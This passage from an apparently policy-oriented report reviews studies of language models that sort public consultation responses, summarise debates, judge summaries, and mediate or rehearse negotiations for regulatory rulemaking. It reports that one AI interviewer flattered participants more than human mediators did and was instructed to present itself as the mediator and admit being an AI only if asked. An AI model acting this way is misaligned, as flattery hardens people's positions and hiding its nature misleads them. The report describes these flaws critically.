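Language models might misread answers written in slang or imperfect English, and the views of people who write that way would then count for less. In the benefits trial, reviewers changed Consult's themes for 27.0 percent of answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6 percent from people who did not. In both groups, 4.4 percent of answers made a point outside the list of themes. These similar rates are somewhat reassuring, but disability was the only characteristic tested, and the reviewers saw Consult's labels first, so these figures leave out any mistake they accepted.

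CAT's developers checked its accuracy against blind labels on about 1,200 crowd workers' answers to three questions. They found no consistent difference in accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or language. The few statistically significant differences were under three percentage points and favoured Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents over white ones. The sample included only 11 people aged 70 or over and seven with no formal qualifications, too few to analyse. Everyone was comfortable enough with English and computers to work on an online research platform. The test covered only the mapping of answers to themes, so it could not show whether some groups' concerns were missing from the list of themes.

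Neither test compared types of organisation. In a dispute over a rule, the worrying bias would be to favour a trade association that uses the agency's vocabulary over a foundry owner who writes three angry paragraphs without a lawyer.

### Savings and wider use

According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a government page on Consult, manual analysis takes months and can cost up to £100,000 per consultation. The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50 to 70 percent of the total cost of a medium-sized consultation, which it defines as about 15,000 responses, and could save the department £1.5 million to £4 million a year. The estimate compares CAT with people carefully analysing every response. Governments don't always do this for large consultations, so some of the estimated saving is money they wouldn't have spent. In those cases, the benefit is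 that more responses get analysed.

The press release says Consult could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year across government, which cost £20 million. *Building better government*, the incubator's overview of its tools, gives those figures as the total time and cost of manual analysis, and Consult can't save all of it while people still approve themes, check the mapping and write the report. The overview also says Consult saved over half a million pounds across 26 live consultations, or roughly £20,000 each. The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* reports 38 consultations in 10 departments and savings of "millions of pounds". Neither document explains how its savings were calculated, and it is hard to see how 12 more consultations could account for the difference. In a smaller exercise on digital inclusion, with 800 responses, the tool found the main themes faster, but officials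 still had to read every response to write the full report.

Both tools spread in 2026. *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026) reported in April that the Department for Transport had rolled out CAT. In July, the UK government's *Consult* (2026) announced a waiting list because demand exceeded capacity. The government plans to offer Consult to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. The housing ministry, MHCLG, has been trying AI on consultations about local plans, where developers and residents often want opposite things. In February, MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) described a first test, and in July its *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) described a pilot.

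The published accuracy figures for Consult and CAT are from 2024 and 2025, and today's models would probably do better. An agency should still test whichever model it uses, because the Department for Transport had to rework its prompts and repeat its evaluation whenever it changed models.

### What a theme count is worth in a negotiation

The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, 48,345 of them through four campaigns. In one campaign, all 970 responses followed a single template. A raw count of themes in these responses would mostly measure which groups are good at organising their supporters, even if none of the submissions were fake. Percentages can also mislead. Nationalisation was the leading written theme in answers about what people most wanted from the water system, but its 19 percent share was of the 361 people who had ticked "other" and explained why, or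 about 70 people.

Counts still have some use to a negotiator, because they help show how each side would fare without a deal. If ten thousand people write in to demand a furnace limit of 20, the environmental group can expect public support if the talks fail, and its negotiator will find it harder to accept 40. But the count doesn't help anyone judge whether a furnace can reach 20. A single engineer's comment showing that the approved monitors are unreliable below 30 would do more to change what the parties can sensibly agree to.

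The two developers differ on how much a theme's frequency should matter. The Department for Transport warns that respondents choose whether to take part, that a common theme need not carry more weight in a decision, and that officials should write "a dominant view was" instead of quoting exact percentages. Makinson and colleagues call the ranking of themes the key driver of policy recommendations, and when the incubator compared rankings in the benefits trial, it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of answers. The department's view is the right one for rulemaking, because a US agency has to answer significant comments, and a comment can be significant even if only one party makes it.

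CAT's golden insights are meant to catch such comments. In the live pilots, CAT found 90 percent of the 749 rare points on the officials' final lists, but the officials had started from CAT's list. The blind test did not score rare themes separately. The evaluation therefore can't show how many rare points both CAT and the officials missed. Reading a random sample won't help much, since it will usually miss a point that only one party makes.

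The length of submissions is another reason for caution. On the questions where the department scored CAT's mapping, answers averaged between 28 and 71 words, depending on the question. A steel company's submission may be a hundred pages long, with its main objection in an appendix. When water companies, regulators and environmental groups sent the water commission long submissions that ignored the questionnaire, policy experts read each one individually instead of leaving them to Consult.

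An agency preparing for talks should do the same, and read everything from a party that might join them or sue. It can use a model to sort the rest and search it for parties nobody has invited. The grid would also be more useful to a mediator if it had one row per party instead of one per letter, so that the ten thousand letters and the environmental group's own submission shared a row. Each party could then check its row before the first meeting, and the foundry owner would notice if the point about the test method was missing. Some parties would use the chance to add new demands, but they could do that at the first meeting anyway.

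## What summaries leave out

The British trials measured whether a model put the right theme labels on each answer. Most of the people who decide on a rule will never open the resulting grid of answers and themes. They will read a few pages of prose that a person or a model has written from it. A concern with its own column in the grid may get half a sentence in those pages or be left out.

Two studies have measured what models leave out when they summarise, one using opinions from the public and one using parliamentary debates. Two other studies, on US rulemaking, are often relevant to the same concern, but they measured how differently models label the same comments and how well models write their own comments.

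### Minority opinions

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked 3,000 people in the United States to write an opinion on one of ten questions, with 300 people per question. Half the questions offered two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. The rest were open, such as how to improve tipping. Five models wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view on a question and rated a summary from 1 to 5. They rated how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

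Scoring 18 models would have taken far more ratings than the researchers had, so they trained a small model on four-fifths of the human judgements to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. The scores for the 18 models are the small model's predictions. They are close together, between 0.55 and 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and giving a model more than about 100 opinions to summarise did not improve its score.

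To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, regardless of whether the writers thought they were in the minority. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower for representation than the rest, compared with a gap of about 0.001 for opinions picked at random.

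The gaps are consistent but not large. One point on the five-point rating equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the average gap for unusual opinions is under a third of a point, and the biggest, on tariffs, is about two-thirds.

There was less than 10 percent overlap between people who felt they were in a minority and people whose opinions were unusual. Those who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly. One said that judging the tariffs would take more data, a point many others had also made. One of the unusual opinions came from someone who uses AI to help brew kombucha and did not feel like a minority. No short summary can keep every unusual point, and leaving out the kombucha harms nobody. But the benchmark's score, like F1, would penalize leaving out the foundry owner's point about the test method no more heavily than leaving out the kombucha.

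### Who disappears from a debate

A summary of a committee session also has to record who said what. The closest evidence comes from *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), in which five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates (1,242 speeches) from 2005 and 2006. Like negotiators, members of the Parliament speak on the record for organised groups, but they were making speeches rather than trading concessions.

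Standard automatic scores for summaries drop only slightly when a summary omits a speaker. Cunningham and colleagues show this with a toy debate in which one speaker wants to spend money on doughnuts, another calls that a waste, and a third prefers pastries. A standard similarity score fell from 0.79 for a faithful summary to 0.71 for one that left out the third speaker, but to 0.62 for one that included everyone in different words. The researchers therefore gave each summary to a separate model, asked it to reconstruct what each speaker had said, and compared the result with the original speech. On this measure, leaving out the third speaker lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.51, though a fair paraphrase scored only 0.56, so the measure still penalizes rewording. Three human annotators checked a sample of 30 reconstructions and judged 96 percent of them accurate.

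Speaking order had the largest effect on which speakers the summaries covered. The two Claude models covered early speakers best. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured speakers at the end and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 covered speakers most evenly.

The models also summarized speeches less faithfully when the original language had less text online, which the researchers estimated from the number of Wikipedia articles. This happened even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so some of the loss may have occurred in translation. The scoring method is also less reliable for those languages.

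Claude's summaries included more of what left-of-centre parties said than of what other parties said. Phi-4's summaries showed the same pattern once the researchers had reduced the effect of speaking order. The difference was mainly in omissions, as the summaries left out more of the other parties' speeches but did not misstate them more often. Nobody has tested whether a similar gap would appear between a union and a manufacturer, but these results would give a manufacturer a fair reason to ask.

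*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also tested for an order effect and found none, using two models and lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions. The most likely explanation is that many people in a large group give the same opinion. If a model neglects the 500th opinion on tariffs, someone near the top of the list has probably said the same thing, and the summary doesn't have to name either person. A summary of a debate, however, has to mention each speaker separately. A committee of 25 or a set of submissions from a dozen trade associations is much more like a debate, so an agency should assume that order matters in those cases.

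### Same stance, different themes

Models can also read the same comment and report different arguments. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture proposal about the foods that shops must stock to accept federal food benefits. The rule affected about 260,000 retailers. Four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium) labelled each comment as supporting or opposing the rule and gave its main argument in one or two words. Each model did this five times, with differently worded instructions each time.

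The models classified comments as supportive or opposed with an average accuracy between 93 and 96 percent, measured on 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves. Their lists of themes were much less consistent. Mistral produced 137 themes on average, Llama 162, Gemini 232 and GPT-5.4 237. The researchers compared two lists by dividing the number of labels that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. This overlap averaged 0.03 between different models and 0.13 between runs of the same model.

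Much of this disagreement is probably about wording, since "food access" and "access to food" count as different labels and a single model agrees with itself on only 13 percent of labels. The researchers also counted how many different themes the four models gave each comment. When the models could choose their own labels, all four agreed on 1.4 percent of comments, and together they gave three or four different themes to 78.3 percent. But one comment in the latter group had labels such as "reduced access", "access" and "food access", which most officials would treat as one theme.

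Some of the differences do matter, and a stance score can't detect them. A convenience store worker opposed the rule because it required stores to display a certain number of units, which would leave perishable food to spoil. In one round, the models labeled the comment "small store burden", "inventory waste" and, twice, "small business impact". All of these labels fit a comment opposing the rule. But an official who reads "small business impact" might offer small shops a grant, while one who reads "inventory waste" might reduce the number of perishable items shops must display, which is much closer to what the worker wanted. Whether a comment supports or opposes a rule is usually obvious from the text, so a model can identify every commenter's position correctly and still misreport their interests to a mediator.

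One way to make the models' themes more consistent is to give all the models the same list. Najera and colleagues told the models to assign each comment one of 17 categories from a codebook by nutrition researchers who had earlier studied the same comments. Full agreement rose from 1.4 to 29.9 percent of comments, and the share with three or four different themes fell from 78.3 to 12.4 percent. But the models' themes matched the researchers' own labels only 41 to 70 percent of the time. Mistral, which had been the most accurate on stance when it chose its own labels, matched the researchers' themes least often, at 41 percent.

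The codebook made the models look more alike without making them reliable. With 17 options instead of 200, two models will often choose the same one even if they have understood the comment differently. Allowing only one category per comment also hides some of what people wrote. Suppose a shopkeeper writes that vegetables will spoil and that the shop has no room for another fridge. If all four models choose "Perishability", the table records full agreement but omits the lack of space. The codebook may also have caused some of the remaining disagreement, since it had separate categories for "Food access", "Access to Healthy Food", "Nutrition" and "Health".

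Najera and colleagues suggest that an agency run several models, keep every model's label, and have officials read the comments on which the models differ. The Department for Transport's tool instead discards disagreement by keeping only the themes that most of its models choose. With the codebook, 266 comments had either three or more themes or a disputed stance, a manageable number to read. Without it, the models disagreed in some way on nearly 99 percent of comments, so officials would have to read almost the entire docket.

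The researchers tried the method on 40 comments, with equal numbers from each level of agreement. One annotator labelled the comments without seeing any model's answer, then saw the models' labels and could revise. The annotator changed 21 of the 40 labels, and nine of the new ones contained ideas no model had offered. This suggests that seeing several readings helps a person think. But nobody reread the comments without the models' labels, so a second look alone might have produced some of the changes. The method also can't catch a point that all the models miss.

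### Feedback that models write themselves

An agency short of time might ask a model what the union would say instead of reading the union's comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by comparing feedback that models generated from proposed rules with the comments people had sent. The results don't measure how well models summarise comments, though people will be tempted to cite them that way.

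The comparison draws on 42.3 million comments to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. To link comments to rules, the researchers had language models split each rule into provisions (single requirements or exceptions) and each comment into separate claims. They grouped near-identical campaign letters so each campaign counted once. They then used search software to find likely pairs of claims and provisions, a small trained model to discard the weak ones, and GPT-5 mini to judge the rest. This produced just over a million links between claims and proposed provisions.

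The headline figure of 42.3 million comments overstates how many the researchers linked. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received 30.6 million of them through its own system, and the researchers have not yet applied their linking method to those. The links come from the 11.7 million comments on the government's main portal, of which about 8.3 million had usable text. The researchers tested the method on the FCC's 2017 net neutrality rule, where an earlier researcher had matched about 1,200 comments with the agency's responses. It recovered 88 percent of those matches.

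GPT-5 mini compared 1,000 comments with the final provisions they were linked to, checking whether agencies had adopted the commenters' wording. It found wording taken directly from the comment in 10.8 percent of cases where the agency had modified a provision and 26 percent of cases where it had added one. The share of all comments with such an effect must be much smaller, because these percentages cover only comments already linked to text that changed. Similar wording also doesn't prove that the comment caused the change. However, a person who checked 70 cases confirmed 80 percent of the adoptions and found borrowed wording in most of the cases that the model had classed as something else, so the rates may be too low for the linked comments.

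One commenter opposed a new block of restricted airspace partly because it would be active on fewer than 36 days a year. The final rule limited activation to 36 days a year. A summary that recorded only "opposes the restriction" would have left out the 36-day figure that ended up in the regulation.

In the test of generated feedback, five models commented on the proposals in 558 rulemakings. When the models worked without extra help, 18 to 30 percent of their claims matched a real commenter's claim. The models made 27 to 40 percent of the claims that people had made. A claim that no commenter made can still be good, so the low match is not in itself a failure.

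GPT-5 mini and people made different kinds of argument. The model drew on experience in 0.8 percent of its claims, compared with 5.8 percent for people, and argued from values in 4.5 percent, compared with 26.6 percent. Sixty percent of its claims concerned procedure, compared with 16 percent of people's. It opposed the proposal outright in 5.1 percent of its claims, compared with 30.4 percent for people. For the furnace rule, such a model might suggest a clearer reporting schedule, but it would be unlikely to mention that the fumes are worst on the night shift or to argue that no worker should have to breathe them.

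*DOCKET* measures how often a model's claim and a person's claim took the same side when both addressed the same point. Four of the five models agreed least often with labour unions, at rates ranging from 26 percent for Llama 3.3 to 61 percent for GPT-5. The paper's appendix cautions that this may not reflect bias against unions, because other human commenters also side with unions least. In comparisons across different rules from the same agency, people's claims took the same side as unions' claims 14 percent of the time, and the same side as other groups' claims 23 to 36 percent of the time. Only six pairs involving unions were available for comparison within the same rule. Subject matter explains part of the low agreement with unions, since three-quarters of their claims were about safety, compared with 6 percent of the models'.

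On this evidence, the models mostly guess what a typical commenter would say. The union has a seat because its concerns are not typical, so these guesses are of little use to a convener who wants to know what it would say. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, and later models may guess better.

### Models as judges

Reading summaries is slow, so agencies will also want a model to check them. The evidence that models can do this is poor when the question is broad. In the study of public opinions, the researchers gave general-purpose models the same summaries and rating instructions as the human raters. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship, was below 0.4 on every criterion, and the best model averaged only about 0.20 across the criteria.

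The judge the researchers trained reached a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, so its scores account for less than a quarter of the variation in them. Some of the rest is personal taste that no judge could predict, and errors partly cancel out in averages over thousands of opinions. Still, the minority finding depends on this judge. It ranked five models in roughly the order people did, but it was least accurate on representativeness, the criterion used for minority views. It might also give unusual opinions low scores regardless of the summary, because its training data included few of them. Comparing unusual opinions with randomly chosen ones doesn't rule this out. A better test would be to ask a few hundred people with unusual views to rate the summaries directly.

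Models judge better when the question is narrow and the instructions are precise. Spangher and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini whether an agency's response addressed a particular comment. At first, its answers agreed with only 67 percent of 274 human-checked matches, because it treated a rejection of a comment as a failure to address it. When the instructions explained that a response can address opponents as well as supporters, agreement rose to 96 percent. An agency could therefore reasonably ask a model whether a summary includes the foundry's point about the test method, but it should not ask whether the summary is fair.

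### What has reduced the omissions

Cunningham and colleagues instructed the models to "give equal attention to all speakers", but this had no significant effect on the order bias in any of the five models.

Breaking the job into steps worked better. The model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. It then combined all the positions into one summary, all the arguments into another, and so on, before writing the final text. This reduced the order bias in all five models. By the study's regression estimates, the score for a mid-debate speaker in Claude Sonnet 4's summaries rose from about 0.17 to 0.26, while the score for the opening speaker fell from about 0.46 to 0.38. A simpler version, which merged the speech summaries in a single step, had little effect on the Claude models and made Phi-4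 and Gemma 3 favour the last speakers even more. Neither version removed the gaps between languages or parties.

To generate feedback, the researchers told the models to write as a union, a company or another type of commenter. This changed the share of claims that matched real ones by at most 2.2 percentage points. The models covered more of the points people had made, mostly because they wrote several times as many claims. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from comments on other rules raised its share of matching claims from 18.1 to 24.7 percent, which suggests that the models lacked information more than instructions, though asking the union directly would presumably help more than either.

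A related problem is that organised parties can be hidden among individual commenters, and a model required to quote its evidence has helped to identify them. *AI as a Research Assistant for Regulatory Studies* (Thevenard, 2026) examined 4,795 comments to Brazil's telecoms regulator that the records attributed to individuals. A model searched each comment for explicit evidence that its writer belonged to an interest group and quoted the passage. Thevenard checked every case the model found, and 1,741 comments (36 percent) were moved into named groups. The study did not test the model without the quotation requirement, so the requirement's own effect is unknown.

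When a summary includes quotations, a reviewer can easily catch invented claims by looking up the quoted passages. Quotations help much less with omissions. To find those, someone has to go through the submissions and look for each one in the summary, as the parliamentary study did with speakers. This would need software for 80,000 comments, but one person could do it in an afternoon for a negotiating committee of 25.

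## Finding the parties' interests and helping them trade

Parties write submissions to argue for what they want, so a mediator who reads them all may still not know what any party would give up. Human mediators usually find this out by talking to each side alone before the parties meet, which they call pre-mediation. In negotiated rulemaking, the convener does part of this through interviews. Mediators in other disputes often skip pre-mediation. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34 percent skipped substantive contact before the first session in civil cases and 61 percent did so in family cases.

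### Interviewing each party alone

Bergen and Kraus built an AI interviewer for this stage from four separately instructed copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One copy holds the conversation. It builds rapport, then asks what the person wants, where their limits are and which issues matter most. It then asks how the other side might see things, how the person handles conflict and how ready they feel. A second copy estimates from the answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much the person cares about each issue and how frustrated, trusting or confident they are. A third, the critic, checks every message before the person sees it and sends it back if, for example, it runs past three sentences or asks more than one question. When the conversation ends, the fourth writes a one-page report for a human mediator that ranks the person's preferences, separates the non-negotiable points from the flexible ones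 and suggests compromises to explore.

In the furnace case, once the manufacturer mentioned the rebuild due in year five, the interviewer would ask whether the company cares more about the limit or the date. If the answer is the date, the report can list the date as firm and the limit as flexible. The environmental group's lawyers would want to see that page, so any agreement on who can read the model's logs should cover it too. An agency would also have to change the instruction that tells the interviewer to introduce itself as the mediator and say it is an AI only if asked.

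Bergen and Kraus first tested the system on 38 students preparing for a dispute between roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the AI and 18 to professional mediators, for eight to ten minutes. On five-point scales, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by about 0.8 with the AI and 0.7 with the professionals. The AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.95 for the mediators. Neither made students feel significantly more ready to understand the other side. The samples are small and may be even smaller than reported, because several of the averages are impossible with whole-number answers from 20 and 18 students but possible with 15 and 11.

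The AI also flattered people more often, with some affirmation in about 37 percent of its messages, compared with 19 percent of the human mediators'. Afterwards, students who had talked to the AI rated the issues as slightly more important than before (up 0.20 on average), while students who had talked to a person rated them as less important (down 0.36). An increase is the wrong result for a mediator. If a model keeps assuring the manufacturer that its concerns are reasonable, the company may enter the talks more attached to its limit of 70.

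To fix this, Bergen and Kraus told the interviewer to challenge vague answers and ask about backup plans, and they gave the critic stricter rules. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 17 percent of messages, and the critic rejected 22 percent of drafts instead of 3 percent. But trust in the mediator no longer rose by a statistically significant amount. The researchers don't report whether the new version stopped people from becoming more attached to their positions, which was the reason for changing it. None of the students went on to negotiate, so nobody knows whether the preparation would have led to better deals.

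### A trade on two issues

An interviewer that talks to only one side can't find a trade, because a trade depends on what the other side values. Someone, human or model, has to compare the reports. Suppose the interviews for the furnace rule show how each party would divide 100 points between the two main issues. Industry gives 70 points to a later deadline and 30 to a looser limit. The environmental group gives 30 to an earlier deadline and 70 to a stricter limit. If going halfway on an issue earns half its points, the possible deals look like this:

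| Deal | Industry | Environmental group |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 35 + 15 = 50 | 15 + 35 = 50 |
| Later deadline, stricter limit | 70 + 0 = 70 | 0 + 70 = 70 |
| Earlier deadline, looser limit | 0 + 30 = 30 | 30 + 0 = 30 |

Splitting both issues looks fair but gives each side 20 points fewer than trading them. In the last row, the mediator gets the priorities backwards, so each side wins the issue it cares about less and both end up worse off than if they had split both issues.

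Now suppose the environmental group's lawyers think a lawsuit is worth 75 points. The group then expects to do better by refusing the 70-point trade, and no mediator can make that deal hold by wording it better. The mediator can look for a different deal. If the group gets the full strict limit and the deadline moves one-sixth of the way towards its preferred date, the group scores 75 and industry scores about 58. A deal slightly better than this for the group could work, but only if industry expects less than 58 without a deal. If industry's lawyers are also optimistic about court, there may be no deal that both sides prefer. The mediator can then question the lawyers' estimates, or tell the agency that it will have to write the rule itself.

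### AI mediators in a live dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (September 2026), Hale and Gratch tested whether an AI mediator could help people find trades in the middle of an argument. They recruited 164 people online to play the seller of a basketball jersey in a dispute with a buyer, played by GPT-4o, who wanted a refund. The two sides had also posted bad reviews of each other and could demand apologies. Sellers divided 100 points among these issues beforehand and could earn up to $3 extra for getting what they had said they wanted.

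Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had a human one and 59 had none. The human mediators were online workers, not trained professionals. The AI mediator used two models. GPT-5 mini read each message and rated the need to step in from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote the mediator's message.

Talks collapsed in 47 percent of disputes with an AI mediator, 54 percent with no mediator and 58 percent with a novice human mediator. Even if the type of mediation had no effect, differences this large would appear by chance more than half the time. Reliably detecting a real gap of 11 points between the AI and the novices would have required over 300 disputes in each group.

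The effect on negative emotion was clearer. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 just before the AI intervened to 0.18 just after, while human interventions had no significant effect. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotions. Its anger scores correlated moderately with human ratings (0.58), but its fear scores hardly correlated with them.

The AI suggested a trade at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the novices. One novice told the parties only that both would "have to make some compromises", whereas the AI proposed specific packages, such as a return for a full refund with both reviews updated. To check whether this paid off, Hale and Gratch calculated each dispute's integrative potential, which measures how much the parties' priorities differ. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their points. For the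 furnace example:

1 − (70 × 30 + 30 × 70) / (70² + 30²) ≈ 0.28

Two parties with identical priorities score 0 and have nothing to gain from this kind of trade. As integrative potential rose, the AI did better relative to the novices on the two sides' combined points, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The comparison left out the disputes without a mediator, so it doesn't show that an AI mediator finds more trades than the parties would alone. Collapsed talks also counted as zero points, so some of the advantage may come from preventing collapses.

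The mediator's job was much easier in the experiment than it would be in a regulatory negotiation, because both the AI and the novices could see each side's points. In a real negotiation, most of the mediator's work would be getting those numbers from a manufacturer.

### Facilitating a group

Regulatory committees have more than two members, and the evidence on groups is less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided donations among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake and five minutes to discuss each decision. In the larger of two experiments, 675 participants held one discussion without a facilitator and two with different versions of a facilitator running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version mostly summarised, and the other asked questions when it detected a problem, such as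 people agreeing without giving reasons.

Neither version significantly increased agreement. Most groups agreed closely anyway, which left little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard, but the transcripts showed no consistent improvement in how evenly people took part. People sent 14 messages per discussion with a facilitator and 15 without one.

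The facilitators also shifted money away from the Global Fund for Women. Groups gave it 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning version, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one, than groups with no facilitator did. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but they found a plausible cause in the transcripts. The facilitators kept repeating the splits that people proposed, which could make an unusual suggestion look like a serious option. If someone on the furnace committee mentions 55 in passing and the AI mediator includes it in three summaries, everyone may start bargaining from 55.

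A facilitator that talks less might avoid some of this. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which a model wrote its own rules for facilitating. It studied transcripts of earlier group discussions and the participants' feedback, and another model judged whether each revision improved the rules. Many of the resulting 53 rules are about restraint, such as staying silent while people are exchanging messages quickly, and asking a question instead of offering numbers that could anchor the group.

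The researchers compared these rules with instructions written by people, using Gemini 3 Flash for both. The 894 participants worked in groups of three. Each group had an open discussion, chose a charity and negotiated over real money with unequal bargaining power. With the learned rules, the facilitator used 29 percent fewer words, and participants rated friction at 1.42 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.60 under the human-written instructions.

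In the negotiation, however, the share of groups that agreed on a valid split fell from 84.6 to 76.8 percent. This could be chance, but the data are also compatible with a drop of about 17 points, so Liu and colleagues go too far in saying that the learned rules preserved all task outcomes. The two sets of groups also took part at different times and weren't randomly assigned, and every group had a facilitator. A committee chair could reasonably borrow the rule about numbers, but the study doesn't show that an AI facilitator helps people reach a deal.

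### Advisers, coaches and delegates

A model can also work for one negotiator instead of mediating between the parties. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to different players, so the right trades made everyone better off. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested a move that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move without asking. Players could turn down the help on any turn, and nobody else could see whether they had used it.

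Access to a delegate appeared to help most. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI captured 53.7 percent of the possible gains from trade. Groups with delegates captured about 8 percentage points more, those with coaches 3 points more and those with advisers less than 1 point more. Only the delegate result was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The comparison is also weaker because groups were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

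Players nevertheless liked the adviser best. When asked which they would choose for another game, 44 percent picked the adviser, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, while 21 percent wanted no AI. Zhu and colleagues explain the mismatch by a "human filter". Trades that began with the adviser's help created more value than trades players thought of alone (3.20 against 2.68 per trade), but players often changed or ignored the suggestions and went back to cautious swaps, such as one chip for one chip. Time pressure probably contributed too, because a turn lasted 60 seconds and the model took more than ten seconds to answer.

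A model can't act as a delegate in a regulatory negotiation, because it can't commit an organisation. It could still be an adviser or a coach, though neither role had a measurable effect on the chip game. These roles might do better over weeks of talks, where a negotiator has time to check a suggestion and ask for a better one. Negotiators would still screen the model's suggestions, which is useful because a trade that looks lopsided to the union's negotiator will probably look lopsided to the workers at the old plant too.

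### Rehearsing against simulated parties

Before the talks, an agency or a party could rehearse with models playing the other participants. The most relevant attempt is a framework for food and health risks in *Tackling One Health Risks* (Fetsch, Savvateev and colleagues, 2025). It builds on *Risk negotiation*, a 2024 article that proposed making negotiation between stakeholders a formal part of risk analysis. The researchers tried the framework on two disputes, one about a bacterium that farmers spray against insects but that may cause food poisoning if it stays on crops, and the other about hunting wild boar to control their numbers.

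Each of three parties writes a position paper. GPT-4o then turns these papers into a list of issues and options, either directly or by simulating a preliminary discussion, and the people correct the list. Each party confidentially scores the issues and options. Models acting for the parties use these scores to negotiate over 12 rounds. The people then receive a report on the most common deals, which they discuss and can change.

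Scoring each option separately is more realistic than the two-issue example above. Because of the rebuild, the furnace manufacturer might value a year-four deadline at almost nothing and a year-five deadline at nearly the full 70 points. The framework also gives one party a veto, so a deal has to reach that party's acceptance threshold, which works like a no-deal alternative. If the environmental group had a threshold of 75, its simulated negotiator should turn down the 70-point trade, and everyone would learn about the problem before the first meeting.

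The participants reached consensus in both disputes. However, members of the project team played the parties in two-hour online sessions, and no group tried the same task without AI. *AI-powered risk negotiation mechanism to support the interaction among sectors* (Sepe, 2025), a slide presentation from the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, lists the two cases under the heading "Used in", so readers could easily think they were real negotiations.

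A rehearsal can predict a deal only if the simulated parties react as the real ones would. The best test of this recreated a public debate in South Korea. In 2017, the country asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and surveyed them several times as they studied and discussed the question. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) simulated this process with six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. For each model, they built 498 agents from real respondents' survey records, using age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six.

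At the start, 57.0 percent of the real panellists who took a side wanted to resume construction. That figure was 59.3 percent after they studied the materials and 59.2 percent after the final three-day session. Among the agents, initial support for resuming ranged from 29 to 89 percent, depending on the model. After the debate, it ranged from 31 to 49 percent, so all six models produced a majority for halting construction, even though every model correctly identified the real panel's recommendation to resume when asked directly.

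The agents' debates also had surprisingly little effect on their conclusions. When each agent spoke three times without seeing what the others said, final support was within 9 percentage points of the result with a debate. Agents were less likely to change sides when the researchers attributed an argument to another participant than when they left it unattributed.

In another of the study's experiments, on other policy questions, about half the agents changed sides during a debate when their instructions left out their starting position. Far fewer did so when a single line restated it. If the manufacturer rehearses against a simulated union, the union may therefore seem stubborn or flexible because of how someone wrote its instructions. The manufacturer could wrongly conclude that its best argument works when the simulated union gave way only because its instructions didn't restate its position.

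The Shin-Kori agents stood in for citizens and had only five facts each. An agent playing a union could draw on the union's submissions and past agreements, and might be more accurate, but those documents record the union's positions and rarely show what it would settle for. Other simulations don't resolve this problem because they also use models in place of people. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, ran over 14,000 mediations based on 330 real Chinese civil disputes. *ProMediate* (2025) includes a five-party negotiation over a hospital's drug policy, which resembles rulemaking in subject but not in participants.

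A negotiator can still use simulated opponents to collect arguments. In Jang and colleagues' debates, the number of different reasons the agents gave nearly doubled over three rounds. Nobody has checked whether real people would give these reasons, but preparing for an argument that never comes up does a party little harm.

### Lawyers, members and the next negotiation

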